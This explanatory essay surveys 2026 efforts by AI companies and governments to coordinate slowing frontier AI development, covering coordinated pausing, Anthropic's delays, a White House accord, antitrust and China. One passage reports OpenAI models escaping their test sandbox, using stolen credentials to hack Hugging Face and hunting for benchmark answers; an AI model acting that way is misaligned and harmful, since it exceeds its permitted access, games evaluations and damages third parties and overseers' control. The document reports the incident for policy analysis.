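Even without a court order, competing companies could slow down together if each agreed to do so on condition that the others did, and each could check that the others had. This approach suits an assurance game because no company has to hold back alone. AI companies discussed it at length in 2026, but nearly all the steps they took that year were ones a single company could take by itself.

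### Two early schemes

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The promise would end a race by having one competitor join another, much like the mergers Armstrong and colleagues suggested. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and a company that wants to carry on can usually find that a rival falls short on one of these. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard, so the promise has evidently not ended their race.

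In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that would apply to every frontier developer. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
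3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, a test result triggers the pause, so developers can sign up without agreeing on how dangerous today's models are. The 2023 open letter asked them to stop immediately, whatever their tests showed. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models count as similar, and companies would probably fight hardest over those two definitions.

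In the scheme's four versions, developers might pause because of public pressure, an agreement among themselves, contracts with a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. The scheme depends entirely on goodwill if it relies on public pressure, but hardly at all if a law requires the pause.

Testing for dangerous capabilities has since become common, but companies have not built the system of joint pauses. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI development.

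### Anthropic asks for a brake

In early June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz reported that co-founder Jack Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his position to driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Anthropic based its argument on how much AI was already speeding up its own work. Claude accounted for more than 80% of contributions to the company's code, and in a survey of 130 employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it.

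Anthropic did not offer to stop first, arguing that a pause by one company would change who leads the field but would not give society the time it needs to deliberate. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The company admitted this would be hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and any developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

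Scher and colleagues consider frontier training fairly easy to monitor because it takes thousands of chips. A large data centre is hard to hide, but unlike a missile silo it has more than one use, and an outside observer cannot tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

Anthropic's own record weakens its case for promises without verification, because a promise that a company can withdraw when the political climate changes gives its rivals little assurance. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that the company had walked back an internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous, and had blamed a political climate that put competitiveness ahead of precaution.

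That week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments must set the rules and that decisions about pace should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI's proposal came out a day before Anthropic's post, so it was not strictly a reply. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an OpenAI blueprint from the same week that would build federal rules out of recent and pending state laws.

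OpenAI is right that companies lack the authority to decide this for everyone. But its position leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it can until a government acts. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator quoted by Axios, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, the kind of rule OpenAI's position seems to call for.

### What the staff of frontier developers requested

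The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. It had 1,171 signatures in an early version and 1,386 in a later one. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The AI workers asked only that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, set a capability level at which work should stop, or promise anything about their own research. They wanted the option of a pause, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they "don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

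Some signers wanted more than the option to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever warned that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. They could all sign despite their different views because the request was only for tools.

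The statement is better evidence of what developers believe than the 2025 call for a prohibition, because the people who signed the statement train the models. An OpenAI engineer who privately wants to slow down can now see that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist worry about the same thing. But rivals cannot tell from a signature what the signer's employer would do if a slowdown began, and most signers cannot make that decision.

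### OpenAI's partial pause

The signers had in mind an incident from earlier that month, when OpenAI was testing the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models escaped their isolated test environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face discovered and contained the attack on its own, days before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

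OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off researchers' access to it, Nolan reported. The company also paused parts of its frontier model development, according to Axios, which does not say which parts or for how long. By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, so the pause either was short or did not affect its main products.

This was close to the situation that Alaga and Schuett had planned for. OpenAI completed part of the second step and publicly disclosed the incident, which is one way Alaga and Schuett suggested notifying rivals. No rival is known to have paused in response. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed whether they did, and the threshold is of limited use to rivals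 if only OpenAI can announce that it has been crossed.

Pachocki wrote soon afterwards that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but defended his employer, which he believed was "trying its best".

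### Three steps in September

On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps, which he said developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators**: every frontier developer gives outside experts ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination**: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
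- **Global coordination**: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Under the plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

By that evening, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division had publicly backed him, an unusual agreement among bitter rivals (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). However, only Anthropic made a commitment. Its first step makes the later ones possible, because companies cannot rely on each other's promises until somebody can check them, but it does not itself slow anything down.

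### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

| Layer | Who does it | What they do |
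|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitors what its models can do and whether they behave, including whether they break into systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversees the other three and receives their reports |

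The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord calls for care in developing AI but does not limit how fast they may develop it, and it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were now taking responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, the second layer needs both a team that notices problems and executives who act on what it finds. The fourth layer might help if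 the board is willing to overrule the executives.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic took its most concrete steps on 30 November, when it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models. The delay, from November to January, would last at least six weeks, and no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

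The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It began moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, after dozens had moved earlier. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this wait an experiment.

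None of these measures depends on what rivals do. Amodei presented them as a demonstration of the law he wants Congress to pass, which would require every company to observe a similar wait, initially about 60 to 90 days. The law would achieve conditional restraint by binding them all at once.

The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Most of the progress continues because Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods during the delay.

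The waiting period causes a longer delay if a company applies it to every new model while AI takes over AI research. The table gives median estimates of how long this would postpone three milestones.

| Wait after each new model | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

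The first two columns of estimates are from Lifland. The last is from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress speeds up, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's estimates. They say the delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

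Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". In these estimates, a 60-day wait gains about a third of a year, and each added day gains slightly less than the one before, so gaining a full year would probably require waiting six months or longer. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) is harsher. Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but only slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

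The forecast of two to three days is a fair test of whether the delay gains time, but Amodei also wanted to make the next model safer. Six more weeks of work on security and alignment could do that even if superintelligence arrives only days later than it would have otherwise. The result depends on what Anthropic achieves in those weeks, which outsiders cannot yet judge.

### What would make such promises credible

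A company considering a joint slowdown has to know that its rivals will comply, that a court won't punish it for cooperating, and that developers abroad won't take the lead. Four things would help, but most of them barely existed in early December 2026.

| What would help | What exists |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has them by choice, and the accord recommends outside audits |
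| Monitoring of computing power | No shared system among companies or countries |
| Relief from competition law | Companies have asked for an exemption, but the Trump administration is hostile |
| An agreement with China | A hotline for reporting incidents, but no limits |

#### Outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators would be good at checking simple promises. Someone with an employee's access can see whether a large training run has started, or which model the researchers are using two weeks after a new one is ready. These checks could help rivals discover a defection sooner, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. Evaluators would find it much harder to check whether a model is aligned, because even the company's own scientists do not know how to do that reliably.

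In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. He discusses Amodei's comparison with banks, some of which have government supervisors working alongside their employees. Karpf argues that those supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines.

He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Paying them the same would make them depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He quotes another critic's complaint that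 METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn gives some evidence for both sides. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the speed-up came from AI assistance. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from the company's products alone. But Anthropic had invited the researchers and could have kept them out.

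Karpf's main charge is that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. This was only partly fair in September, when Amodei was already asking governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and it is less fair now. In November Amodei called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block the use of dangerous models, even inside the company that made them. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm and preventing states from passing stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses these positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Karpf's point about money and authority still applies to today's evaluators, because no law protects them.

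#### Monitoring computing power

Given the estimate of two to three days, evaluators and inspectors who confirmed only that a company had not begun pretraining would miss the experiments that produce most of the progress. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Checking such a cap would require records of how each company divides its chips between research and customers. Evaluators might collect those records at one company, but rivals would need some assurance that everyone was counting the same way.

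Governments have so far shown more interest in where chips go than in how they are used. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he supports three proposals before Congress, which Mowshowitz names as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These restrictions could help the United States stay ahead while it slows down, but they would not show China that American companies had slowed down, or show those companies what Chinese developers were doing with the chips they have.

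#### Competition law

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell, because customers usually pay more for less. A promise between AI companies to delay their next models looks very similar. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers. Alaga and Schuett had identified this obstacle in 2023 and suggested that companies could reduce the risk by communicating through a third party, such as a shared auditor.

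The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep new competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a law may take years and an agreement could start sooner, but a cartel would make the same requests.

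Critics of big companies are no more sympathetic to the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

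Miller is probably right about sharing test results and safety methods, since sharing them takes nothing away from customers. An agreed speed limit is riskier because its purpose is delay. If Congress set a waiting period by law, companies would not need to agree with each other, which would avoid most of that risk.

#### An agreement with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to slowing down, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He hopes slowing down will gain an extra year or two, which is longer than that lead. American companies would therefore fall behind before the slowdown ended, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or a lack of chips slowed them.

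Lifland instead concludes from the same short lead that reducing risk to a very low level would require an international agreement, because he thinks it would take many years of slowdown. His group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects any pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

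Bessent's claim that China won't pause is untested, since nobody has offered China a verifiable agreement. But the objection to pausing first is reasonable, because a lead of a few months could disappear during the talks. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September towards an incident hotline with China. Each side could use a hotline to warn the other that its models have escaped, much as developers would warn each other under coordinated pausing, but neither could use it to check what the other is training.

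### Who gains from a slowdown, and who wants none

When Amodei published his September plan, Anthropic was, by Karpf's account, winning the race, and it was preparing to sell shares. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

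A leading company can gain from a slowdown if its rivals slow down too. If it is two months ahead and everyone waits 60 days, it keeps its lead and has more time to sell its current products. If it waits six weeks alone, its lead shrinks to about two weeks. A company that wanted only to protect its position would ask for a joint delay and avoid delaying alone. Anthropic has asked for a joint delay but has also begun one alone, which is some evidence of good faith.

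The evidence is weaker than it looks, because delaying alone may have done Anthropic little harm. If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it probably slows Anthropic's own research only slightly too. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed, though they may have had other reasons to buy. A longer delay, or one that applied to research as well as pretraining, would be a better test.

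Rivals have not followed. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin noted. In September, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that frontier developers use, opposed slowing down. He later signed the White House accord, which calls for audits but does not limit how many chips anyone may buy, and said there that trust and innovation "are not in conflict".

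The Trump administration also opposes a general slowdown and has resisted new safety laws, but it has held back particular models. In June 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for about three weeks. It then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, after officials found it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A company that slowed down under them could not tell whether the government would treat its rivals the same way.
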